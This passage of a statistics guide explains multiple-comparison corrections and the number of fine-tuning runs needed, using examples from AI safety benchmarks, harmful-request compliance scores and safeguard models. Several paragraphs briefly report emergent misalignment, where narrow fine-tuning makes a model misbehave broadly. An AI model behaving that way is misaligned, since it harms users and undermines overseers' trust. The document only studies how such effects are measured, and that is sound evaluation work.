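To see why Holm's method works, suppose *m*<sub>0</sub> of the null hypotheses are true. The first false positive can only come at the smallest of their p-values. At most *m* − *m*<sub>0</sub> other tests come before it, so its threshold is at most α/*m*<sub>0</sub>. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that any of the *m*<sub>0</sub> p-values falls below α/*m*<sub>0</sub> is at most α. Holm never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni. Bonferroni's main advantage is that matching confidence intervals are easy to compute.

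The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most *i*α/*m*.
3. Declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate when tests are independent or have some forms of positive correlation. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any dependence by dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. If every null hypothesis is true, all discoveries are false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some effects are real, controlling the false discovery rate is a less strict requirement than controlling the family-wise error rate. *How Much Human Label Variation Does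 Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of disagreement between human annotators, therefore bases its conclusions on Holm and uses Benjamini–Hochberg only to check whether they depend on the stricter correction.

### Nine p-values from a safety benchmark

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 100 four-turn conversations with simulated Chinese teenagers. Ten conversations covered each of ten "mechanisms" by which risk builds up over several turns. A judge model scored every conversation from −2 (clearly enabling the risk) to +2 (safe and helpful). The lowest average, −0.79, was for relational pressure, where the user builds a relationship and then appeals to it.

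Wang and colleagues averaged each model's scores for each mechanism. The scores differed clearly between mechanisms (Friedman test, p = 0.00000003), so they used signed-rank tests to compare relational pressure with each of the other nine. The table shows the Holm values from the paper and adds the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg values.

| Relational pressure against | Raw p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
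|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose reversal | 0.00024 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| Request narrowing | 0.00049 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 | 0.0022 |
| Progressive intent | 0.00073 | 0.0066 | 0.0051 | 0.0022 |
| Safety-state update | 0.0093 | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.021 |
| Information-boundary shift | 0.0127 | 0.11 | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| Topic interruption | 0.041 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.061 |
| Rule accumulation | 0.080 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
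| Harmful composition | 0.102 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Cross-turn reference | 0.399 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Six results are significant without correction, five with Benjamini–Hochberg, and three with Holm or Bonferroni. Holm stops at the fourth-smallest p-value because 0.0093 is above 0.05/6 = 0.0083. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the fifth-smallest p-value is significant because 0.0127 is below 5 × 0.05/9 = 0.028, but the sixth is not, because 0.041 is above 6 × 0.05/9 = 0.033.

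All nine tests share one reference category, so their results are positively correlated. Two-sided tests correlated in this way don't quite meet the conditions for the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, although the procedure usually works well for them. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version doesn't need those conditions, and it leaves the same three results significant as Holm does.

A family of nine tests may also be too small. Relational pressure has the lowest average of the ten mechanisms, and the paper gives no reason for choosing it as the reference before seeing the scores. An analyst who picks the lowest category and compares it with the rest has in effect searched all 45 pairs, because the widest gap always involves the lowest category. If all ten mechanisms were equally difficult, a Bonferroni correction for nine tests would then give at least one false positive about 15% of the time, by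 a normal approximation. The conclusion here doesn't change, because the three smallest p-values are still significant after a Bonferroni correction for 45 tests, with corrected values of 0.011, 0.022 and 0.033.

The correction does not account for the small number of conversations. These tests use the 13 models as observations. All the models received the same ten conversations about relational pressure, and a different ten might have been easier.

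### Why different gaps can have the same adjusted p-value

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library for such comparisons and applies it to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction over all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant. These gaps were 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, yet all three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

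The reason is how Holm's procedure calculates adjusted values. It multiplies the smallest p-value by *m*, the next by *m* − 1, and so on down to 1 for the largest. If a larger p-value gets a smaller product than one before it, the procedure raises that product to the highest one so far. In the table above, rule accumulation gives 0.080 × 3 = 0.24 and harmful composition gives 0.102 × 2 = 0.20, so both get 0.24. The three MMLU gaps, which have the largest p-values of the 36 and multipliers of 3, 2 and 1, share a value for the same reason. The value carries over to larger raw p-values, not to smaller ones as Chandrahas writes.

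The other five gaps all have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, which is probably the lowest the permutation test could produce. With 10,000 random shuffles, the lowest possible unadjusted p-value is 1/10,001, and 36 times that is 0.0036.

The right size for the family is 36, because which models are neighbours depends on the scores. With Holm, a family of only the eight neighbouring pairs would have given the same 0.065, because the last three multipliers are always 3, 2 and 1. By a normal approximation, all three gaps would have been significant without a correction. Chandrahas had only total scores, so had to use an unpaired test. A paired test on the individual questions would probably be more powerful, so it might separate these models too.

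### What a correction costs

If a test with a normally distributed statistic has 80% power at the 0.05 level, the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. A correction that raises the critical value from 1.96 to *z* lowers the power to Φ(2.80 − *z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Models | Pairwise tests | Critical value with Bonferroni | Power | Data needed to restore 80% power |
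|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.96 | 80% | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 6 | 2.64 | 56% | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 36 | 3.20 | 35% | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 190 | 3.65 | 20% | 2.6 times |

As the number of comparisons grows, correcting for them reduces power quickly, but the sample size needed to restore it grows slowly. Going from one test to 190 requires only 2.6 times as many observations, so an evaluator who can add prompts cheaply should plan for the corrected significance level from the start. Additional fine-tuning runs cost much more.

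How much power a test loses under Holm's correction depends on the other results, because each rejection makes the next threshold less strict. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* sensibly draws a conclusion from a test only if the power to detect a specified effect at the corrected level is at least 80%, and otherwise reports the estimate and its interval.

### Corrections that use the correlation between tests

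Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence, so they are stricter than necessary when tests are strongly correlated. A permutation-based correction measures the dependence from the data. Suppose an evaluator compares IA³ with LoRA in 20 matched settings on each of the 11 HEx-PHI categories:

1. Calculate the 11 p-values.
2. Toss a coin for each setting. On tails, reverse the sign of its difference in all 11 categories at once.
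3. Recalculate the 11 p-values and record the smallest.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The adjusted p-value for a category is the share of repetitions in which the smallest p-value was no higher than that category's original one.

Reversing all 11 signs together preserves the correlation between categories. If two categories were perfectly correlated, Bonferroni would still correct for two tests, but the permutation method would in effect correct for one. This permutation method is called single-step *minP*. A step-down version, like Holm's method, drops each category from the family once its null hypothesis is rejected. Like the sign-flip test, *minP* assumes that the differences would be symmetric around zero if the two methods being compared did not differ.

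This calculation needs every model's score on every mechanism, so the nine p-values from the adolescent benchmark allow only a rough estimate. Comparisons with a shared reference have a correlation of 0.5 if all the categories are equally noisy and their errors are independent. If the test statistics are also normally distributed, a step-down correction would give adjusted p-values of about 0.046 for the fourth result, where Holm gives 0.056, and about 0.053 for the fifth. Four results would then be significant instead of three.

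Arawjo lists overly conservative corrections as a common mistake in small evaluations. Bonferroni is one example, because comparisons on the same items are strongly dependent. The evalstats package widens the intervals for all pairs so that they hold simultaneously, and groups models into rank bands when it can't separate them. Accounting for the dependence can add only modest power to pairwise comparisons of models whose scores are equally precise. Tukey's range test, which uses the exact correlation between the pairs, raises the power in the table above from 56% to 59% for four models and from 35% to 38% for nine. The gain can be much larger when the tests cover overlapping outcomes, such as accuracy in one category and total accuracy.

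Permutation corrections also help when some tests have too little data to reach a low p-value. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026) tests a hypothesis about word order in many language families, most of which have only a few languages. Holm counts every test in full, even the many that could never be significant, so the paper uses step-down minP. It rejects the simpler option of leaving out small families because the cutoff would be arbitrary. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does use a cutoff, excluding comparisons with fewer than three runs on either side. The number of runs doesn't depend on which side scored higher, so this cutoff can't favour a particular result. A stricter cutoff would have been reasonable, because a Mann–Whitney test of three runs against three can't reach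 significance either.

### Choosing the family

Taraghi and colleagues warn that their many tests may still inflate the family-wise error rate despite the Bonferroni correction. The warning is justified across outcomes, because they made no correction there. Within a single outcome, Bonferroni keeps the error rate for the six pairs of methods at or below the chosen level, provided the individual p-values are valid.

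The study has 12 safety outcomes (the total and 11 categories) and 40 fairness outcomes (four measures, each overall and in nine categories), with one Friedman test for each. If the methods had no effect on any outcome and the 52 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 93%. The outcomes overlap, so the true chance is probably lower, but the expected number of false positives would still be 2.6, however correlated the tests are.

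Taraghi and colleagues found a significant difference between methods on 35 of the 52 outcomes, including all 12 for safety, and between base models on 34. Chance can't plausibly explain so many. Even 2.6 false positives would be only about 7% of the 35, although settings that share a base model may push each test's error rate above 5%. The conclusion that the choice of method matters therefore doesn't depend on the missing correction, but a claim about a single fairness category might. Readers can't check such a claim from the tables, which mostly give only "p < 0.05" or an effect size. With exact p-values, they could apply Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to any family of tests they chose.

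No formula determines which tests to correct together as a family. Treating each test as its own family means making no correction, and nobody corrects for every test they run in a career. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave broadly, gives the most useful rule: a family is a set of tests from which the researcher could have picked the best result. The paper corrects across interventions compared with the same baseline, because any of them could have become the main result, but it does not correct its primary comparison, a single hypothesis fixed in advance.

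By this rule, a claim that fine-tuning is most harmful in one of the 11 HEx-PHI categories needs a correction over all 11. A planned comparison of IA³ with P-Tuning on total safety doesn't need a correction for the fairness tests. Other papers group their tests in similar ways. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses one family of tests for each experiment and outcome. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an economics experiment, groups its tests by subject and adds a joint correction over all of them, which it treats as a conservative upper bound.

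When the choice of family is debatable, an author can report results for more than one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of why reinforcement learning with random rewards sometimes improves a model, applied Holm within seven families of 10 to 150 tests and again over all 290. In one comparison, accuracy changed by more than ten points in 16 of 32 runs trained with a maths instruction in the prompt and in none of 32 trained without it. The adjusted p-value was 0.0004 within its family of 15 tests and 0.009 over all 290, so the choice of family didn't change the conclusion. Accuracy ended at 5% or lower in eight of the runs with the instruction and in none without it. The raw p-value for this difference was 0.008, which became 0.10 within the family and 1 over all 290.

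A large family of tests can also make significance impossible. One of the seven families contains 32 tests on other models, none with more than eight pairs of runs. The lowest p-value that eight pairs can give is 0.0078, but under Holm's method no test is significant unless the smallest p-value is below 0.05/32 = 0.0016. So none of the 32 tests could have been significant, even though one comparison found a difference of 47 points.

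*EnvOS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, preregistered its families of tests. If a result passes the correction within its own block of tests but fails a correction across all tests in the paper, the paper notes this next to the result. The note takes only a few words and lets readers decide which family they care about.

No correction is needed when a claim requires every test to succeed. For example, a developer might claim that safety has not fallen by more than an acceptable margin in any of 11 categories only if a non-inferiority test at the 5% level succeeds in each one. If safety has fallen by more than the margin in even one category, the developer can make a false claim only if that category's test gives a false positive, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. However, requiring every test to succeed reduces power. If each test has 90% power and the tests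 are independent, all 11 succeed only 31% of the time.

### Planned and exploratory tests

A test is planned if the researcher chose it before seeing the results and exploratory if not. Planned tests are easy to count, but the total for exploratory tests should include comparisons the researcher would have made if the data had looked different, which nobody can count. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their 290 tests after inspecting the results, so the correction covers those tests but not all the earlier choices.

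They also specified six further tests before the formal runs of a separate experiment, in which they trained two versions of a model on exactly the same responses and random rewards. One of the six was significant after correction (raw p = 0.0074, Holm-adjusted p = 0.044). It showed that with responses from the earlier version, the later version's accuracy changed more, up or down. The same result would not have survived correction as one more exploratory test in a family of 291. Planning a few important tests in advance therefore preserves statistical power and makes the result more credible.

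Planning a correction in advance only helps if the analysis follows the plan. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered replication study, specified a Holm correction over a family of four tests, but the original analysis code left it out. An earlier version of the paper then corrected over 16 tests. The final version returns to the registered four, keeps the 16 as an exploratory check and discloses the deviation. All four planned tests pass easily, so the mistake did not affect their outcome, but if the p-values had been near 0.01, correcting over 16 tests instead of four could have changed which tests passed.

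### Follow-up tests based on mean ranks

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, popularised a different way to compare many methods. A Friedman test comes first, followed by the Nemenyi test for all pairs. With *k* methods and *n* settings, two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least this far apart:

$$CD=q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}}$$

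The constant *q*<sub>α</sub> already includes the correction for all pairs. Its value is 2.569 for four methods at the 0.05 level. In the earlier made-up example with five settings, the mean ranks were 3.8 for IA³, 3.0 for LoRA, 2.0 for Prompt-Tuning and 1.2 for P-Tuning. The critical difference is 2.10, so only IA³ and P-Tuning differ significantly. Signed-rank tests on five settings could not have given a significant result for any pair.

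Benavoli, Corani and Mangili objected to this approach in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* (2016), mainly because the gap between two methods' mean ranks depends on the other methods in the study. Suppose A scores higher than B in ten settings and lower in another ten. If three other methods always score below both, A and B have equal mean ranks. If the three other methods instead fall between A and B whenever A wins, and below both whenever B wins, A is four places ahead of B in ten settings and one place behind in the other ten, an average lead of 1.5. The critical difference for five methods and 20 settings is 1.36, so A is now significantly better than B, although neither method's scores have changed.

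Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair directly with a signed-rank or sign test, and Taraghi and colleagues used signed-rank tests. The raw p-value for a pair then doesn't depend on the other methods, but the corrected p-value still does. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) shows that, under Holm's correction, whether two algorithms differ significantly can depend on which others are in the comparison. An author could exploit this by adding or dropping weak competitors. Fixing the list of models in advance prevents this, and reporting the raw p-values makes it easier to detect.

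### The case against routine correction

Some statisticians and epidemiologists think that researchers should usually not correct for multiple comparisons. Rothman (1990), in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*, argued that corrections guard against a possibility no empirical scientist believes in, that every association is due to chance. Corrections reduce false positives only by creating more false negatives, and Rothman thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. Perneger (1998), in *What's Wrong with Bonferroni Adjustments*, added that it makes little sense for the meaning of one comparison to depend on how many others the researcher ran. Perneger preferred that researchers just describe which tests they did and why.

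The argument about false negatives is strong in safety work, where missing real damage is usually worse than a false alarm. If fine-tuning has done no damage, a developer who screens 11 harm categories will get 0.55 false alarms on average, and retesting each alarm on new prompts removes about 95% of the false ones. But the argument doesn't justify picking the best of many results and presenting it as if it were the only test. The objection about a world without any effects applies less to Bonferroni and Holm than it seems to, because they limit false positives even when some of the effects are real. Perneger's complaint about dependence on other tests is correct, but a reader who sees only the best of 36 results needs to know about the other 35.

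Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, proposed an alternative. A *hierarchical model* treats related effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates them together. If the true effects have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the observed effect *y<sub>j</sub>* has standard error σ<sub>*j*</sub>, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_j=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_j^2}\,(y_j-\mu)$$

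This pulls every effect towards the average, and noisy ones most of all. Suppose safety falls by ten points in one of 11 categories, with a standard error of five, while the average change is −2 and the true changes have a standard deviation of three. The estimates for that category are:

| Method | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −10 | −19.8 to −0.2 |
| Bonferroni for 11 tests | −10 | −24.2 to +4.2 |
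| Hierarchical model | −4.1 | −9.2 to +0.9 |

Bonferroni widens the interval without changing the estimate. The hierarchical model moves the estimate and also narrows the interval, because it uses information from the other ten categories. It also counteracts the exaggeration that comes from selecting the most extreme result. The example treats μ and τ as known. A full analysis would have to estimate them, which would make the interval somewhat wider.

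The method assumes that the effects are similar enough to share a distribution. That may be reasonable for 11 harm categories measured on the same scale, but not for a mixture of safety scores, accuracy and bias. With only four base models or four fine-tuning methods, the data provide little information about τ, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. Shrinkage can also hide a real problem. If fine-tuning damages one category for a specific reason, such as training data about that subject, an estimate pulled from −10 to −4 understates the harm. An analyst who knows of such a reason can build it into the model. For the most dangerous categories, it is safer to also report the separate estimate and collect more data.

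## Deciding how many training runs are enough

Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned every setting three times and averaged the results. An evaluator might repeat training to estimate the average score, to measure how much the score varies between runs, or to check whether some runs fail badly. Three runs can give a rough average, but they give very little information about the variation and usually miss a failure that affects one run in ten.

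### What each extra run adds

Suppose the scores of repeated runs follow a normal distribution. With *n* runs, a mean of $\bar{x}$ and a sample standard deviation of *s*, the 95% interval for the true mean is

$$\bar{x}\pm t_{n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The critical value $t_{n-1}$ is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, compared with 1.96 if the standard deviation were known. Going from three runs to five halves the width of the interval, and most of that gain comes from estimating the standard deviation more precisely.

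The true standard deviation σ has its own 95% interval, which uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom:

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\le\sigma\le s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

Counting failures doesn't require assuming that the data are normally distributed. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, all *n* runs succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no failures.

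| Runs | 95% interval for the mean | True standard deviation, as a multiple of *s* | Chance of missing a failure that strikes 10% of runs | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48 *s* | 0.52 to 6.3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | ± 1.24 *s* | 0.60 to 2.9 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | ± 0.72 *s* | 0.69 to 1.8 | 35% | 26% |
| 29 | ± 0.38 *s* | 0.79 to 1.4 | 5% | 10% |

In the earlier example of three runs with a measured standard deviation of 3.6 points, the true standard deviation could be from 1.9 to 23 points. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 10% of runs needs 29 runs, which few people can afford for a single setting.

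Comparing two methods takes more runs than estimating one average. With three runs per method, a t-test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 3.1 times the standard deviation between runs. With five runs per method, the difference must be at least about 2.0 times the standard deviation, and with ten, 1.3 times. If the standard deviation is four points, these differences are about 12, 8 and 5 points.

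More responses from one finished model, such as the three per prompt that Larsen recommends as a minimum, can't replace these runs.

### How an average hides a failed run

Suppose fine-tuning lowers safety by 30 points in one run and leaves it unchanged in two others. The average change is −10, the same as if all three runs had lost 10 points, so a signed-rank test on setting averages cannot distinguish the two cases. In the example study, the changes under P-Tuning had a standard deviation of 10.88 points, so a setting with an average of −10 would not look unusual.

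If every run loses ten points, the developer needs another method, but if one run in three loses 30 points, the developer may be able to keep the method and test every model before release.

Adding a confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. If the changes in three training runs are −30, 0 and 0, the 95% interval runs from −53 to +33 and p = 0.42, so a very large loss in one run looks like an inconclusive result. Changes of −9, −10 and −11 have the same mean of −10, but their interval runs from −12.5 to −7.5.

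Common outlier rules also fail with only three runs. A rule that flags runs more than two sample standard deviations from the mean can never flag one of three, however bad it is, because no value in a sample of *n* can be more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* sample standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.15 for three runs. The evaluator needs a criterion that doesn't come from the three scores themselves, such as a minimum acceptable score or a sign that training went wrong.

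Averages are even less useful when the scores have two peaks. Suppose a method gives a safety score of 92 in 80% of runs and 40 in the other 20%, so the true mean is 81.6. The average of three runs is 92 with probability 51%, 74.7 with probability 38%, and 57.3 or 40 otherwise, so it is never within six points of the true mean. In the most likely case, all three scores are 92 and the evaluator concludes that the method is stable.

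*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that scores had two peaks when models added longer numbers than those they had trained on. As the models got larger, the most common score jumped suddenly, while the mean changed more smoothly. According to the paper, a single run, or the mean of a few, will probably be close to the most common score. It suggests separating the probability that a run succeeds from the scores of the successful runs. Otherwise, a gradual rise in the failure rate could look like a sudden collapse in safety.

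### The runs that the example study left out

Taraghi and colleagues removed 29 broken models, 11% of all their training runs, before averaging. The table shows how many they removed for each base model.

| Base model | Runs trained | Invalid output | Conversation collapsed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 72 | 4 | 13 | 24% |
| Mistral | 72 | 4 | 2 | 8% |
| Gemma | 48 | 0 | 4 | 8% |
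| Qwen | 72 | 2 | 0 | 3% |

Llama lost a far larger share of its runs than any other model, and nearly all of the lost runs used Prompt-Tuning. The study's description of Llama as the most stable model for safety across methods therefore covers, in effect, only the other three methods.

It makes sense to exclude broken models, because a judge may label a nonsensical answer to a harmful request as safe when it simply helps no one, and a high safety score would be meaningless. The rule also used conversational quality, so the researchers could not use it to drop safety results they disliked. But quality and safety were positively correlated among the remaining models, so filtering on quality also partly filters on safety.

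Exclusion mainly hides the failure rate. At least 15 of the 18 Prompt-Tuning runs on Llama failed, which is probably the most useful fact about that combination for anyone choosing a method. The high learning rate can't explain all of these failures. Only six runs used it, so at least nine failures happened at the lower rate.

Excluding outliers probably also made Prompt-Tuning look safer. The paper's check with a second judge covered all 12 Prompt-Tuning models trained with recipe 3, three for each base model. LLaMA-Guard 2 labelled 28.8% of their responses unsafe, giving an average safety score of 71.2, which is 10.1 points below the base models. The paper's hyperparameter analysis, which uses the same recipe but removes outliers, gives a loss of only 6.3 points. For the other three methods, the two calculations agree to within 0.2 points. The most likely explanation is that the excluded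 Prompt-Tuning models were less safe than those kept, so removing them cut the measured loss by more than a third.

Prompt-Tuning already did worse than IA³, and including the broken models would probably have widened the gap, so excluding them doesn't weaken the study's main finding. But the exclusion does matter to a reader who wants to know how much damage Prompt-Tuning can do.

The remaining averages also differ in reliability. If two of a setting's three runs drop out, its average is a single score, with three times the variance of an average over all three. The signed-rank test does not adjust for this difference.

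A clear report of exclusions gives the number of runs trained, failed and kept in every setting. It also states the exclusion rule and whether the researchers chose it before they saw any safety scores. A fixed minimum, such as a quality rating of 4 out of 10, is easier to defend than Tukey's fences, which depend on the rest of the data. If many models break, the middle half of the ratings widens and the fences may exclude fewer of the broken models.

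Evaluators who exclude runs can report the results with and without them. A run that produced no usable output has no safety score, but evaluators can still include it in a rank-based test by giving it the lowest rank. If they replace failed runs with new ones, they have to disclose this, because three successful runs out of eight attempts would otherwise look the same as three out of three.

### How much safety varies between training runs

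Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the variation directly. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two datasets of ordinary instructions, using five random seeds for each combination. After each of five passes through the data, they sent the models the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The harmfulness score is the share of requests the model fulfilled.

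The score varied most for the Llama model after four passes through the Dolly dataset, at a temperature of 0.7. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five training seeds, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. That range suggests a standard deviation of about four points. Randomness in the responses accounts for some of this, but with 440 prompts it adds a standard deviation of two points at most. Because this was the most extreme case, four points also overstates the typical variation.

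Five runs were more than enough to show that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination of base model and dataset. Detecting a difference of three or four points between two fine-tuning methods would be much harder.

Fraser and colleagues also found that the Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0. They warn that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded otherwise, because the ranges for the two temperatures overlap. But the overlap alone doesn't show this. They tested the same five models at both temperatures, so the comparison is paired, and every model could have been more harmful at 0.7 despite the overlap.

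Research on *emergent misalignment* also shows why random seeds matter. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Only two showed it consistently across seeds.

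The other ten models may have varied between runs or never become misaligned, since either would count as failing to show the effect consistently. If "consistently" means in every run, the criterion also gets stricter with each added run. A model that becomes misaligned in 80% of runs would meet it 51% of the time with three runs and 33% of the time with five. The share of misaligned runs, reported with its interval, is easier to compare across studies.

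### Seed studies outside safety

Researchers in other areas have repeated training far more often. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, 2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, 2,100 times across four tasks. They changed only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data, which mattered about equally. The standard deviation between runs was 0.28 percentage points on a sentiment task and 6.9 points on RTE, a small dataset where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on RTE and one other small dataset had two clear peaks, because some runs learned the task and others did little better than always guessing the most common answer.

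The same study shows how extra runs can produce misleading results. Its best BERT run scored 77.3% on RTE, while two earlier papers had reported about 70%, and BERT now appeared to compete with newer models on some tasks. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Reporting the best run of each method therefore favors whichever method had more runs.

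Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, traced failed runs to a problem early in training, in which the signal that updates the model's lower layers almost disappears. They counted a run as failed if it did no better than always giving the most common answer. Training longer with a lower learning rate and a standard correction in the optimiser largely prevented these failures. Many researchers had blamed small datasets, and many more runs did fail when Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples. But when they trained on those 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full dataset, only one run failed across all three tasks, with 25 seeds per task.

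A high failure rate may come from the training recipe, which the developer can fix, rather than from the method. If half the runs in a pilot fail, fixing the recipe is a better use of compute than training 20 more models with it.

Seeds can still matter a lot in newer work. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on 13 tasks. The standard deviation, which they label "VAR", was 0.07 points on one task and 18.2 on another version of RTE. Mean accuracy on the latter was 69.6%, so some runs had probably learned the task while others had failed. Because the spread varies this much between tasks, a number of runs that is more than enough for one benchmark may be far too few for another.

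Training runs with similar overall scores can also differ in their answers to individual questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied across runs with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to 5% of the questions on average. In a safety evaluation, models with the same score may comply with different harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues also cite a survey of 85 language-processing papers, which found that more than half used random seeds in risky ways and 24 relied on one fixed seed.

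Training a model from scratch seems to be fairly stable at small sizes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across random seeds, but two runs at the largest size were outliers. Only those two had sudden spikes in their training loss (the error that training tries to reduce). A random sample of three of the ten largest runs would miss both outliers 47% of the time. Training already computes the loss, so evaluators can use it to spot suspicious runs even when they have only three.

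For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and spent weeks comparing datasets and recipes. When they retrained one configuration with new random seeds, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

To find out how many runs they would have needed, they used the standard formula for comparing two groups, where Δ is the true difference:

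$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 1.28 to 90% power. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting the researchers' largest effect, 6.3 points, takes about 11 runs per configuration, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points takes about 40. The researchers could not do that many runs in either case.

These numbers are very uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. With those limits, the formula gives anywhere from three to about 400 runs for the larger effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also suggest that roughly one run in three may score about eight points low, but one low score in three runs is compatible with any rate from 1% to 91%.

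The same three models differed little on two other measures. All three reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and their median reasoning length was 132, 148 and 152 words. But the model from the low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. An evaluator therefore can't use a pilot on one measure to decide how many runs another measure needs.

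### A significant result from three runs

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports significant results with only three runs per model. RealGuard is a *safeguard*, a model that checks whether requests and responses are harmful. Liu and colleagues trained it at three sizes and compared each with the same size of GuardReasoner, an earlier safeguard. They compared mean F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The last column below is a new calculation.

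| Size | Average gain (points) | Standard deviation between runs | Raw p | Holm p | Holm p if GuardReasoner varies as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.21 | 0.17 | 0.0062 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| 3 billion | 1.76 | 0.20 | 0.0041 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| 8 billion | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.0050 | 0.012 | 0.048 |

All nine runs beat the corresponding GuardReasoner model. A signed-rank test on three runs could not have given a p-value below 0.25. The t-test can give a lower one because it also uses the size of the gains, which are seven to nine times the standard deviation between runs, but it assumes a normal distribution. Liu and colleagues state this assumption and also report confidence intervals. The interval for the smallest model is 0.80 to 1.62 points.

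Three runs are too few to test the assumption. Suppose nine runs in ten gain about 1.2 points, with little variation, and the tenth loses 15. The method then lowers the score by 0.4 points on average. Yet an evaluator with three runs will see only the small gains 73% of the time, and the improvement will be highly significant in a t-test. Nothing in the RealGuard results suggests that such collapses happen, but three runs per size can't rule them out.

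The other assumption is that GuardReasoner's score is a fixed number. RealGuard's training starts from the published GuardReasoner weights, so this is reasonable for a claim that further training improves those particular models, whose scores don't depend on any new random seed. A claim that the RealGuard method is better than the GuardReasoner method would also have to account for variation in GuardReasoner's score, because training GuardReasoner again would give a different one.

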